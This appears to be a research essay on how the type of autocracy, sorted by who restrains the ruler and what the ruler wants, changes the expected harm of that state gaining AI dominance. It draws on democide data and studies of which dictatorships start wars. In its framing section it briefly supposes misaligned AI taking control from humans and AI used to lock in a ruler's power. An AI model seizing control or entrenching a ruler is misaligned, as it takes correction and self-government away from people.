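# How the type of autocracy changes the expected value of its AI dominance

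## What is being compared, and what kinds of autocracy are there?

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose rulers do not owe their office to fair and reasonably competitive elections. Most people since the first settled communities have lived under one. According to *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, autocracies rule roughly 40 percent of the world's nations and use their power in very different ways. They include both the fastest-growing countries and the worst-managed ones. Some start more than their share of wars, while many others live in peace with their neighbours and do not oppress their citizens.

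Governments, companies and researchers now ask what would happen if an authoritarian state were the first to build artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to reorder the world. They usually treat this as a single, very bad outcome, whatever the type of autocracy. Whether they are right depends on how much autocracies differ in ways that would change the value of the outcome, and on which of them could plausibly build such AI first.

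### A choice between two dangers

Suppose a government holds a small lead in AI, and its engineers warn that they may not be able to make the next system do what they intend. The government can press on and risk building a system nobody controls, or slow down to do safety work and risk letting an authoritarian rival overtake it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Its argument is partly that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may end that dependence. It is also partly about safety, because laboratories in a close race would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling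 Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this fear of a rival's dominance is itself a hazard because it leads policymakers to remove safeguards that might slow their own side. He thinks security requires stronger regulation instead. Abiri and Anthropic agree that a close race is bad for safety but disagree about the remedy.

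Either remedy needs an estimate of how bad the authoritarian victory would be, and there has been little debate about that. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* criticizes people for treating the answer as an axiom. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, AGI for artificial general intelligence and USG for the US government.) *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, from June 2026, discusses the same doubt. Anthropic's main reason for singling out the CCP is that no other regime is so able to use advanced AI to cement its rule, but it then extends its concern to any powerful authoritarian system. That step from one regime to the whole class needs checking.

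*AI dominance* means control of AI so far ahead of everyone else's that its holder can decide the course of the world. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains how a state might use such a lead. The state could conquer its rivals, or it could make them change their policies or hand over critical systems by threatening them with weapons they cannot match.

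*Ruler-aligned AI* reliably does what the people controlling the regime intend, whether or not that is good, so the outcome depends on the ruler. As *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts it, an AI aligned with Stalin "probably won't usher in utopia". *Misaligned AI* pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the relevant case here is AI that takes control from humans. An autocracy can build such AI as easily as a democracy can. If it does, the type of regime hardly matters, because the regime is no longer in charge. Differences between autocracies therefore matter mainly when the autocracy's AI is ruler-aligned.

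*Lock-in* means that one set of values or rulers stays fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct it. No regime has achieved this. 80,000 Hours says that foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the trouble that comes when a leader dies or steps down have prevented it. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime after 12 years, for example. A regime with a large enough lead in AI might suppress both foreign rivals and dissidents, and it might instruct an AI system, which does not age, to keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler's death. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a permanent totalitarian regime below 1 percent, but it calls its calculation highly simplified and says it is very uncertain.

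The *expected value* of a choice is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people has an expected death toll of 100. Such averages can mislead when the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme cases make up most of the total. If harm by autocracies is distributed this way, the typical autocracy is a poor guide to the expected harm. An estimate that assigns every autocracy the same expected harm may then be too high or too low, depending on which type is likely to gain AI dominance.

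### Who can restrain the ruler?

Political scientists have mostly sorted autocracies by how power works inside them. The oldest distinction still in wide use comes from Juan Linz's 1964 article on Franco's Spain. Linz argued that Spain, which was plainly not a democracy, was not totalitarian either. Scholars at the time recognised only those two stable kinds of political system. Linz compared regimes on four dimensions: how much independent social and political life they allow, whether they have a guiding ideology, how power works at the top, and how far they mobilise the population.

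An *authoritarian* regime, in his sense, tolerates some independent groups. It has a "mentality", a loose set of attitudes, rather than the worked-out doctrine of a totalitarian regime. It mostly doesn't mobilise people for mass political activity. A leader or small group rules within limits that are vague on paper but fairly predictable in practice. A *totalitarian* regime has destroyed almost all independent organisations. It proclaims a utopia as its goal, enrols people in many compulsory organisations and condemns private life. Its leader's power has no defined limits, which endangers his colleagues as much as anyone else. Of the nine members of Stalin's Politburo in 1930, five had disappeared or been shot by 1937.

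This scheme was too coarse because it put nearly every nondemocratic country in one category. Linz and Stepan showed this in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, using annual ratings of political rights and civil liberties for 167 countries from 1978 to 1987. They set aside 42 democracies, which left 125 countries. Nine of these received the worst possible score every year and so could count as totalitarian. The other 116, almost 93 percent, would all have to be classified as "authoritarian".

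They therefore added two types. *Post-totalitarian* regimes, such as most Soviet-type states by the 1980s, keep the official party and doctrine, but fewer people believe the doctrine, and party procedures put some check on the top leader. In *sultanistic* regimes, one man treats the state almost as his personal property. He rules at his own discretion, fills the state with relatives and cronies, and serves no larger purpose. Linz had described this type at length in work from 1975, reissued as *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes* (Linz 2000). The name comes from Max Weber and implies nothing about religion. Linz and Stepan's examples include Haiti under the Duvaliers and the Philippines under Marcos.

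Linz's categories thus combine restraint with ideology. Barbara Geddes separated the two in 1999 by classifying regimes only by who holds power: a dominant party, the military as an institution, or a single dictator whom neither a strong party nor a unified military can restrain. She called the last kind *personalist*. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) extended the scheme to 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, adding monarchies and some rarer types. They classify each regime by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus.

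Classifying military dictatorships takes judgement. A rival data set counts a dictatorship as military if the dictator wears, or ever wore, a uniform. Geddes and her co-authors think that this lumps together generals who answer to other generals and generals who answer to no one. To tell them apart, they check, for example, whether the dictator has had fellow officers killed or jailed. In their account, many officers in a disciplined army command armed men, so they can credibly threaten to remove a dictator who ignores them and promise to back one who consults them. In a divided army, junior officers may not obey, so neither the threat nor the promise is very credible.

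Jessica Weeks, who studies how dictatorships go to war, devised a simpler scheme that classifies autocracies by whether regime insiders can punish the leader and whether the people around him are civilians or soldiers. A *machine* is a civilian regime whose senior figures can hold the leader to account, and a *junta* is its military counterpart. A *boss* is a civilian leader without such restraint, and a *strongman* is a military leader without it. Weeks applied the scheme in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and found that machines are no more belligerent overall than democracies.

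Machines and juntas are *elite-constrained* regimes: senior party, family or military figures can punish or remove the leader. Bosses and strongmen run personalist ones.

### What does the ruler want?

To tell what a ruler would do if unconstrained, we have to sort autocracies by aim instead. A *developmental autocracy* relies on economic growth and competent administration to survive. A *kleptocracy* exists mainly to enrich the ruler and a small circle. In a *theocracy*, clergy or sacred law have final authority over the state, and the rulers want obedience to God. A *revolutionary ideological regime* took power by revolution and tries to remake society according to a doctrine.

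The standard data sets are not much help here. *Variable*, a codebook entry from the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute, lists the ten categories that Geddes and her co-authors use. Theocracy is not among them, although the same scholars describe Iran after 1979 as a theocracy. Axel Hadenius and Jan Teorell's list does include theocracy, according to QoG's *Regime Type*. Neither list includes kleptocracy or developmental rule.

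*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues for looking at aims anyway, especially *terminal preferences*, the things people want for their own sake. The more technology lets powerful people get what they want, the more the outcome depends on what they want. The most worrying preferences are those of *ideological fanaticism*, which combines absolute certainty in a doctrine, hatred of those outside it, and willingness to use any violence for it. All three have to be present in some strength. Someone who held Nazi beliefs but remained open to evidence might still change his mind, and hatred without willingness to use violence stays inert.

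Fanatical regimes can follow quite different doctrines. Some doctrines are *ethnonationalist*, and regimes that follow them grant full standing only to a single people, defined by descent. Others are *universalist*, meant for all humanity, so outsiders can in principle join by converting. This difference would matter to foreigners under the regime's power.

Sorting autocracies by their rulers' aims is difficult because nobody can observe a preference directly, and rulers have every reason to misdescribe theirs. The problem is worst for the most reassuring category, "developmental", which describes a strategy more than an ultimate goal. A party that delivers growth because growth keeps it in power may stop caring about growth once something else keeps it in power. Loot, sacred law and the remaking of society look more like things rulers want for their own sake, although every revolutionary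 party has cynics in high office. Jeane Kirkpatrick also sorted by aims in 1979, when she distinguished traditional from revolutionary autocracies by what their rulers set out to change.

### Eight regimes on both schemes

The table classifies eight regimes by restraint and aim. Where the scholars named in a column heading did not classify a regime, the entry is based on their definitions, and a specialist could dispute several of these entries.

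| Regime | Linz and Stepan | Geddes and colleagues | Weeks | Chief aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China under Deng | Post-totalitarian | Party | Machine | Growth |
| Singapore | Authoritarian | Party | Machine | Growth |
| Zaire under Mobutu | Sultanistic | Personalist | Strongman | Loot |
| Saudi Arabia | Authoritarian | Monarchy | Poor fit; closer to boss as one royal gathers power | Dynastic rule, sacred law |
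| Iran since 1979 | Between authoritarian and totalitarian | No exact category | Between machine and junta | Obedience to God |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | Totalitarian | Party, with one-man control | Boss | Remade society |
| North Korea | Totalitarian and sultanistic | Party-personalist | Boss | Remade society, later the dynasty's survival |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | Totalitarian | Party, with Pol Pot dominant | Boss | Remade society |

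The two schemes group regimes differently. Stalin and Mobutu belong together by the test of restraint, since neither faced any that was effective, but Stalin set out to rebuild a society and Mobutu to enrich himself. Linz and Stepan draw the same contrast between Stalin and Rafael Trujillo, dictator of the Dominican Republic. People inside and outside the Soviet Union asked whether Stalin's policies were consistent with Marxism-Leninism, but nobody had reason to ask whether Trujillo's were consistent with Trujilloism. In their view, ideology gave the totalitarian leader a constraint that the sultanistic one lacked. That may be so, but Stalin's doctrine also gave his followers reasons to take part in things that no one would have done to enrich Mobutu.

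Restraint on a leader can also change a great deal while the regime's declared aim stays the same. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its official doctrine, but senior officials gained some control over the leader.

Real regimes also mix types. Four of the ten categories in the Geddes data set are hybrids, such as "party-personal". North Korea has the compulsory organisations and official doctrine of a totalitarian state, but Linz and Stepan list Kim Il Sung's rule among regimes with strong sultanistic tendencies, and power there has passed from father to son. Saudi Arabia combines a ruling family with religious law and oil income. That income makes it a *rentier state*, one that lives on revenue from a source such as oil and hardly needs its citizens' taxes or labour. The Loop's *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'* groups it with Singapore among ten high-capacity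 autocracies that score well on following rules, but notes that Saudi leadership is more personalised. In Iran, clergy hold the highest offices, and commanders of the Revolutionary Guard also belong to the ruling elite.

A regime can change type while the same party stays in power. Geddes and her co-authors define a regime by the group that rules and its most basic rules for choosing leaders and policies, so they count Communist China as one continuous regime, while Weeks divides it into at least two. In *Jessica Weeks*, a University of Wisconsin profile, she placed Mao and Stalin among the unchecked leaders, and China after Mao and the Soviet Union after Stalin among the machines. Such a shift tends to follow the death of a dominant leader. Linz and Stepan explain that the surviving elite, who have lived in fear of one man's discretion, use the opening to make sure the next leader has less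 of it. A later leader may still gather the power back.

Joseph Wright, a co-author of the Geddes data set, has suggested measuring regimes by degree for this sort of reason. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (2014) describes his method, which reduces 25 variables to two scales, one of them the strength of the party. A country can then move along the scales from year to year, and his example is Communist China. Measuring by degree is more useful for the AI question because a label based on a regime in 1980 may be a poor guide to who can restrain the ruler, and what the ruler wants, when AI dominance comes within reach.

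### Four outcomes

Three outcomes bear most directly on whether an autocracy's AI dominance would be a catastrophe. *Expansion* is the use or threat of force to bring other peoples under the regime's control. *Cruelty* is harm that rulers inflict on purpose, by killing, torture, imprisonment or terror. It should be distinguished from harm caused by neglect or blunder, because deliberate harm is better evidence of what the rulers would do with greater power.

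*Lock-in* is the third, and autocracies already differ in how long they last. In the Geddes data, military regimes had about a 13 percent chance of collapsing in any given year, against about 2 percent for monarchies. Across all types, the regime survived the fall of its dictator about half the time. These regimes had to rely on human soldiers and mortal leaders, so the figures are at best a weak guide to how long a regime with dominant AI would last.

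A fourth outcome is the welfare of ordinary subjects, because death counts miss much of it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to the North Korean state, but nearly half of the country's 26 million people are malnourished, and South Koreans are more than 20 times richer.

An autocracy's AI dominance could be worse than the alternative even if its subjects lived well. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, one of the few attempts to judge a particular autocracy instead of autocracy in general, tentatively concludes that the average subject of a CCP-led future would live fairly well. It suggests that day-to-day repression might even ease once revolt had become impossible, but acknowledges that entrenched regimes have rarely loosened control. It still favors an American lead, partly on the grounds that a Chinese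 lead would probably mean less work on preventing an AI takeover. It also argues that power would stay with a few leaders whose moral ideas nobody could challenge, and that the resulting future, even if comfortable, might fall far short of the best one available.

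## How unevenly is the harm done by autocracies distributed?

No autocracy has held AI dominance, so an estimate of what one would do with it has to start from what autocracies did with armies, police and camps. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, lists 116 events of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million people, and the ten worst killed 181 million of those, or 68 percent.

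Those ten include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the First World War, three separate entries for the Second World War, and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Althaus and his co-authors think ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of them. The other two are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers, and the Congo Free State, where the main motive was greed.

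### Deaths by regime and by motive

The paper also divides the deaths by type of regime and by motive. The third and sixth rows of the table below are calculated by subtraction.

| Division | Category | Deaths (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | Totalitarian | 153 | 60% |
| Regime | Authoritarian | 76 | 30% |
| Regime | Democratic or non-governmental | 24 | About 10% (democracies under 3%) |
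| Motive | Fanatical | 174 | 69% |
| Motive | Non-fanatical | 40 | 16% |
| Motive | Neither of these | 39 | 15% |

The percentages fit a total of 253 million deaths, not 266 million, of which 153 million would be 57.5 percent. According to a footnote, this part covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. The 39 million deaths in the last row presumably come from cases with mixed or unclear motives.

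Totalitarian rule and fanaticism overlap heavily. Fanatical actors in totalitarian regimes killed 138 million people, and only 15 million deaths under those regimes lacked a clearly fanatical motive. Outside those regimes, fanatics caused 36 million of about 100 million deaths. Some of the overlap is a matter of definition, because a totalitarian regime is one that enforces an official ideology.

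Althaus and his co-authors argue that totalitarian leaders' ideology came before their power. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906. This is good evidence that fanatics build totalitarian states, but weaker evidence about how much their beliefs mattered compared with their freedom from restraint, because these men had both. For example, nobody knows how many people Stalin would have killed if his colleagues had been able to remove him.

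### Why the average is a poor guide

The events on the list killed an average of 2.3 million people each (266 million divided by 116). Without the ten worst, the average falls to 0.8 million (85 million divided by 106). Most familiar quantities change much less when the largest values are removed. For example, removing the ten tallest people from a group of 116 adults would lower the average height by a centimetre or two.

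The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event kills more than *x* people is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the smallest size on the list, 100,000 deaths, and α (alpha) sets how quickly larger events become rare. Doubling *x* halves the probability if α is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 2.

When α is greater than 1, the mean is α*m*/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls towards 1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Sorting the events into brackets that double each time (100,000 to 200,000 deaths, 200,000 to 400,000, and so on) shows why. If α is 1, each bracket holds half as many events as the one before, but those events are twice as deadly. Each bracket therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and because there is no last bracket, the sum grows without limit. If α is above 1, each bracket adds less than the one before,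 and the sum converges.

A mean of 2.3 million corresponds to an α of about 1.05, barely above 1, the limit at or below which the mean is infinite. This rough calculation from one summary figure cannot show that the underlying distribution has a finite mean, because any finite list has a finite average and the method therefore always gives an α above 1.

The true mean must be finite because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, but this doesn't make the historical average much more reliable. If α is 1 and the ceiling is 8 billion deaths, events that kill more than 100 million people contribute almost 40 percent of the expected deaths. No event since 1800 has been that large, so an average of past events leaves them out.

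A sample mean from such a distribution is also unstable. One more event with 40 million deaths would raise the list's average by 14 percent. Someone compiling the list in 1913 would have missed at least six of the ten worst events and had little reason to expect them.

The harm is distributed as unevenly across regimes as it is across events. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) estimated that governments killed 169 million unarmed people between 1900 and 1987, which he called *democide*. Harff (1996), a genocide scholar, contrasts democide with the narrower concept of genocide in a critical review of the book. Democide also includes deaths in labour camps and from the indiscriminate bombing of cities. Four regimes account for 128 million of Rummel's total: the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China.

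As far as Rummel could tell, most regimes committed no democide. His *Statistics of Democide* (1997) counts 432 state regimes in the period, including some democracies, and finds that 141 committed democide.

Separating totalitarian from authoritarian regimes doesn't remove the problem, because each group has its own extreme cases. The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 86 percent of the deaths that Rummel attributes to totalitarian regimes, and Nationalist China alone accounts for about 35 percent of the authoritarian total. The totalitarian average therefore mostly reflects three states. The average for all autocracies combines those three with many governments that killed few people or none, and no real regime looks much like either average. For AI dominance, it is more useful to ask how likely a given regime is to be one of the extreme cases.

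### How much depends on the authors' choices

Althaus and his co-authors proposed the theory and also decided which killings were fanatical. They say they are not historians and are uncertain about many of the classifications. Their standard is also fairly easy to meet. For the eight fanatical entries among the ten worst, they claim only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes. Fanaticism therefore played a substantial part in the 174 million deaths, but its absence would have prevented fewer than 174 million.

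The list also depends on how events are grouped. If the Second World War were a single entry, two smaller events would join the ten worst. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars, and the authors expect it would reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven. Neither change would alter the general picture much.

Excluding accidental famines has a larger effect. The total of 253 million leaves out famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, on the view that Stalin deliberately made it worse. Adding both excluded cases would leave the totalitarian share at about 59 percent. The democratic share could rise from under 3 percent to roughly a tenth if the famines in India counted against Britain as a democracy, but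 others would dispute that label for a colonial government whose subjects could not vote it out.

The authors exclude these deaths because deliberate killing is better evidence of what rulers want. One critic thought this reasoning was circular, because anyone who selects intentional killings will find fanatics. The authors answered that people also kill intentionally for money or strategic advantage, as two of their ten worst cases show. That answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't settle how to classify rulers who let people die because saving them would be inconvenient.

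*Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021) uses different criteria, including a much lower threshold of 1,000 deaths. It counts killings by colonial powers to protect their economic interests, as well as the wilful neglect of policies that could save millions in a famine. Such neglect may be better evidence about an unfanatical autocrat than massacres are, since he might not want to kill anyone but still not care whether people live.

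Althaus and his co-authors apply their rule inconsistently. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another rebellion in nineteenth-century China) and the Congo, they include deaths from hunger and disease because the records rarely separate them from direct killings. They estimate that violence directly caused about half the deaths in the two Chinese cases.

The totals are uncertain. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard 2022) gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths from mass killings since the start of the twentieth century. Rummel thought the number might conceivably approach 360 million. He put deaths in the Soviet camps at almost 40 million, which most historians who have used the Soviet archives consider far too high. But even if his Soviet total were cut from 62 million to 20 million, totalitarian regimes would still have killed more than three times as many people as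 authoritarian ones.

### Deaths per year and per person ruled

A regime that rules a billion people for 40 years has more opportunity to kill than one that rules a million people for five. The totals in Althaus et al.'s data do not adjust for this. Rummel also calculated the share of the population that each regime killed, then averaged these shares across regimes of the same type.

| Regime type | Killed 1900–87 (millions) | Average share killed over a regime's life | Average share killed per year |
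|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.0 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Authoritarian | 28.7 | 1.06% | 0.21% |
| Totalitarian | 138.0 | 4.15% | 0.40% |

The ranking is the same on all three measures, but the gap between totalitarian and authoritarian regimes is smaller for annual killing rates than for total deaths. Totalitarian regimes killed 4.8 times as many people, but their average annual rate was only 1.9 times as high.

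The ranking also holds across the range of Rummel's estimates. In *Statistics of Democide*, his highest plausible figure for domestic killing by authoritarian regimes is below his lowest for totalitarian regimes, both as a total and as an annual rate. His sample is less reassuring, because it contains all 141 state regimes that committed democide but only 73 of the 291 that did not, and he picked those 73 himself to represent a range of cultures and political systems.

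Individual regimes fit the ranking much less closely. Rummel classifies nine of the 15 regimes with the highest annual rates of killing in *Death by Government* as authoritarian. The Khmer Rouge come first by a wide margin, but the next six are all authoritarian. Several of them killed people because of their nationality or descent: Armenians under the Young Turks in the Ottoman Empire, Serbs in wartime Croatia, and Germans in Poland after 1945. In these cases, the motive for the killing is more informative than the degree of state control.

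Annual rates also distort the comparison. Five of the six regimes with the highest rates lasted less than five years, so a single campaign of killing dominates their figures. The Soviet rate, by contrast, is an average over 71 years, including the calmer decades after Stalin. And since every regime counts equally in the average for its type, Mongolia carries as much weight as China. Dividing all deaths under each type of rule by all the years that people spent under it would probably make the totalitarian record look worse by comparison. Totalitarian states existed for only part of the period since 1800, while authoritarian governments ruled much of humanity for most of it.

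For AI dominance, the most serious defect of the rates for individual regimes is that they leave out foreigners, who would be most of the people at the mercy of a dominant regime. Rummel estimates that Nazi Germany killed about 21 million people, fewer than 800,000 of them its own citizens. Its annual rate is therefore only 0.09 percent, lower than that of Romania under its last two kings. Imperial Japan killed almost 6 million people and has no domestic rate.

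Rummel's *Statistics of Democide* found that killings of foreigners formed a separate pattern, largely unrelated to the type of regime. But domestic killing had a correlation of 0.5 with his measure of totalitarian power, so the measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in domestic killing.

Later research on mass killing also supports the broad ranking. Atsushi Tago and Frank Wayman tried much lower thresholds, down to a single death a year, and still found autocracies, especially communist ones, prone to mass killing. But they did not find a statistically significant tendency towards the narrower category of genocide and *politicide*, the killing of people for their political affiliation. Regime type therefore helps predict mass killing in general more than it helps predict whether a government will try to destroy a particular group.

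### Conquest without an ideology

A critic of Althaus and his co-authors objected to their emphasis on fanaticism, arguing that many of history's worst mass killers didn't need it, including the Mongols and Western colonisers. The Mongols had a superior method of warfare and wanted an empire. The colonisers were far better armed than the peoples they subdued, and would probably have taken the land whatever they believed. On this view, the underlying cause is unequal power, and ideology is often only a justification.

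Many relevant atrocities happened before the period the dataset covers. Rummel's *Pre-Twentieth Century Democide* describes how ancient conquerors pillaged captured cities and massacred their inhabitants. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. If Althaus and his co-authors had included both slave trades and classed them as non-fanatical, the fanatical share of deaths would have fallen from 69 percent to about 61 percent. But an earlier starting date would also add religious wars and persecutions, so its net effect on that share is unclear.

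The authors replied that preventing fanaticism might still have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They also noted that Genghis Khan may have believed that heaven had destined him to rule the world. The critic thought this point was weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated other religions. It did, and believing in one's own destiny is very different from hating everyone of a different faith.

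Their better argument is that a conqueror who only wants territory and obedience has no reason to make his victims suffer for its own sake, and he can bargain or change his mind. This difference in motive matters more if AI makes resistance hopeless. The conqueror would then gain little from killing, while a ruler who hates a people would still have a reason to kill them.

They also argued that unequal power can reduce violence, because weaker states avoid wars they are sure to lose. Their example is American predominance from about 1990 to 2015, when there were few large wars between states. But the United States was a democracy, so the example is little evidence of what an unrestrained autocrat would do. In the colonies, powers with superior force often caused mass death even when the outcome was never in doubt.

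The critic concluded that the remedy is to spread power widely, because nobody can guarantee that a benevolent ruler will remain benevolent. AI dominance is by definition an extreme inequality of power, the condition he considers most dangerous, whichever autocracy achieves it. The ruler's aims could still make the result much better or worse, but the Mongol and colonial cases show that a dominant power can be dangerous to the people it conquers even without a fanatical doctrine.

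## Which kinds of dictatorship start wars?

A ruler's beliefs only partly predict the danger he poses to other countries. The Mongols, for example, built an empire without a fanatical doctrine. Jessica Weeks looked instead at who can punish a ruler if he starts a war that goes badly. Most earlier research had contrasted democracies with dictatorships as a group, but in *Strongmen and Straw Men* she argued that some dictators have to answer to insiders for their foreign policy, and that this can make them as cautious as elected leaders.

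### What a ruler stands to lose

In the regimes that Weeks calls machines and juntas, senior officials or officers can remove a leader whose war fails. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, ordered the invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and his fellow officers forced him out within days of Argentina's surrender that June. Saddam Hussein had no colleagues who could remove him, and he stayed in power for 12 years after an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991. By Weeks's count, only 12.5 percent of personalist leaders who lost wars fell from power within two years.

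An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a leader values victory at 1 unit and keeping his office at 2, and fighting reduces his payoff by 0.1 whatever the outcome. If a defeat has a 50 percent chance of removing him, he loses 1 unit from it on average, and attacking benefits him on average only when his chance of winning is above 55 percent. If a defeat has a 12.5 percent chance of removing him, he loses 0.25 from it on average, and attacking benefits him whenever his chance of winning is above 28 percent. A ruler who would probably keep his office after a defeat can therefore serve his own interests by starting a war he will probably lose.

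Fear of colleagues makes a leader cautious only if those colleagues are wary of war. Weeks expects civilian officials to be more sceptical of force than officers, who are trained to look for threats and to see force as an effective answer. Japan's wartime prime minister, Tojo Hideki, was not an unchecked dictator, since the country's elite made him resign in July 1944 after the loss of Saipan. But his accountability did not prevent the war, because many of the officers around him had wanted it as much as he did.

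Weeks also argues that someone who becomes an unchecked ruler by outmanoeuvring or killing every rival is likely to be more ambitious than most politicians and readier to use violence. It should matter little whether he began as a soldier or a civilian. Weeks therefore expected strongmen (unchecked military rulers) to be the most belligerent, followed closely by bosses (their civilian counterparts), then juntas, then machines.

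### How often each type starts a dispute

To test this, Weeks used records of militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. She paired the world's states so that Egypt as a possible attacker of Israel is a separate case from Israel as a possible attacker of Egypt. This gave 901,540 pair-years from 1946 to 1999. For each, she recorded whether the possible attacker started a dispute. She then estimated how the likelihood of starting one varied with its regime type, allowing for other influences such as military strength.

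Another version of the test compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. This removes the influence of anything about a pair that never changes, such as a mountain range between them. But it excludes pairs that never had a dispute, since they have no change in outcome to compare. That left only 29,051 pair-years, about 3 percent of the total. Long-lived regimes also add little information to this test, because their type seldom changes.

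Weeks found that machines started no more disputes than democracies, while juntas, bosses and strongmen started more. This undermines the usual assumption that any autocracy is more warlike than any democracy. Juntas restrain their leaders and still start more disputes than democracies, which suggests that who surrounds the ruler matters as well as whether they can remove him.

Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, made a similar comparison using the categories of Geddes and her colleagues. He estimated that a boss is about three times as likely as a democracy, and about six times as likely as a monarchy, to start a dispute with a given country in a given year.

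Those ratios apply to small probabilities. Suppose a democracy has ten possible targets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a dispute with any given one. Over 20 years, it has an 18 percent chance of starting at least one dispute. A boss with triple the annual chance would have a 45 percent chance. That is much higher, but more than half of such bosses would still start no disputes in that time.

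Geography matters much more than regime type. In Kim's simplest model, a shared border multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 40. Most states can't do much harm to distant countries, so the historical data mainly describe how regimes treat the few neighbours within their reach.

### Belligerent generals or hostile neighbours?

Kim mainly disputes the idea that military rule itself makes a state aggressive. He argues that a country with a contested border needs a large army, which is well placed to seize power. The contested border would then cause both the junta and the fighting.

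He found that juntas are two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in those without. No other type of autocracy was systematically linked to such rivals. He then tested how much of the juntas' belligerence remained after controlling for territorial rivals. The table shows his estimates converted into odds of starting a dispute relative to a democracy, so 2 means twice the odds. "n.s." means the difference from democracies is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

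| Type of regime | No allowance for rivals | Allowing for territorial rivals | Also allowing for lasting differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 (n.s.) |
| Machine | 1.2 (n.s.) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 (n.s.) | 0.9 (n.s.) | 0.5 |

Juntas start significantly more disputes than machines when Kim doesn't account for rivals. When he accounts for territorial rivals, the estimates are 1.7 for juntas and 1.3 for machines. Chance could explain that gap, though there may still be a real difference. He then adds a separate baseline for each pair of countries, on the reasoning that some pairs would clash often under almost any governments. With this addition, machines look slightly more belligerent than juntas, but chance could explain that difference too.

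Better evidence for Kim's view is that juntas started more disputes than machines did over territory, but not over other matters. If officers just liked using force, they should have started more disputes of both kinds. Kim admits that he treats territorial rivalries as given, although military rulers may stir them up to strengthen their own position. If they do, controlling for rivalries hides part of the harm that military rule causes.

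Bosses show the opposite pattern and are unusually belligerent only in disputes that are not about territory. A junta that fights because its borders are insecure might become less aggressive if AI dominance meant that no neighbour could threaten it. There is less reason to expect this of a boss, whose conflicts have less to do with insecure borders.

In *Institutions of the Offensive*, Lai and Slater (2006) had earlier given a different reason why military regimes are belligerent. They think researchers have paid too much attention to whether one man makes the decisions and too little to the institutions that keep a regime in power. A ruling party can control society and hold the elite together, whereas an army has to rely mostly on repression. Military rulers are therefore less secure and start disputes abroad to rally support at home. In data from 1950 to 1992, Lai and Slater found that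 military regimes started more disputes than single-party regimes, whether or not one man dominated them.

If they are right, bosses should be no more dangerous than machines, because neither depends on the army to stay in power. Kim's estimates contradict this in every version of his test. *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans's study of all leaders between 1919 and 1992, is also evidence against the idea that insecure leaders look for fights. It found that a higher risk of losing office made leaders less likely to start a crisis. That fits Weeks's account better, since a leader who might lose his job has more reason to avoid a failed war.

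Weeks's finding about unchecked rulers therefore holds up fairly well, but her finding about soldiers doesn't. Kim's data also contradict her ranking of strongmen above bosses, because bosses are consistently the most belligerent. Kim does mention one piece of evidence for Weeks's view of soldiers. Horowitz and Stam studied more than 2,500 leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found that those with military service but no combat experience were the most likely to start armed conflicts. But this finding is about leaders' own backgrounds, and many military men have led civilian regimes.

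### Are machines really as peaceful as democracies?

The result about machines matters most for AI dominance because it suggests that an autocracy need not be especially warlike. But Kim's preferred models contradict that result. In them, the odds that a machine starts a dispute are about one and a half times the odds for a democracy, a statistically significant difference.

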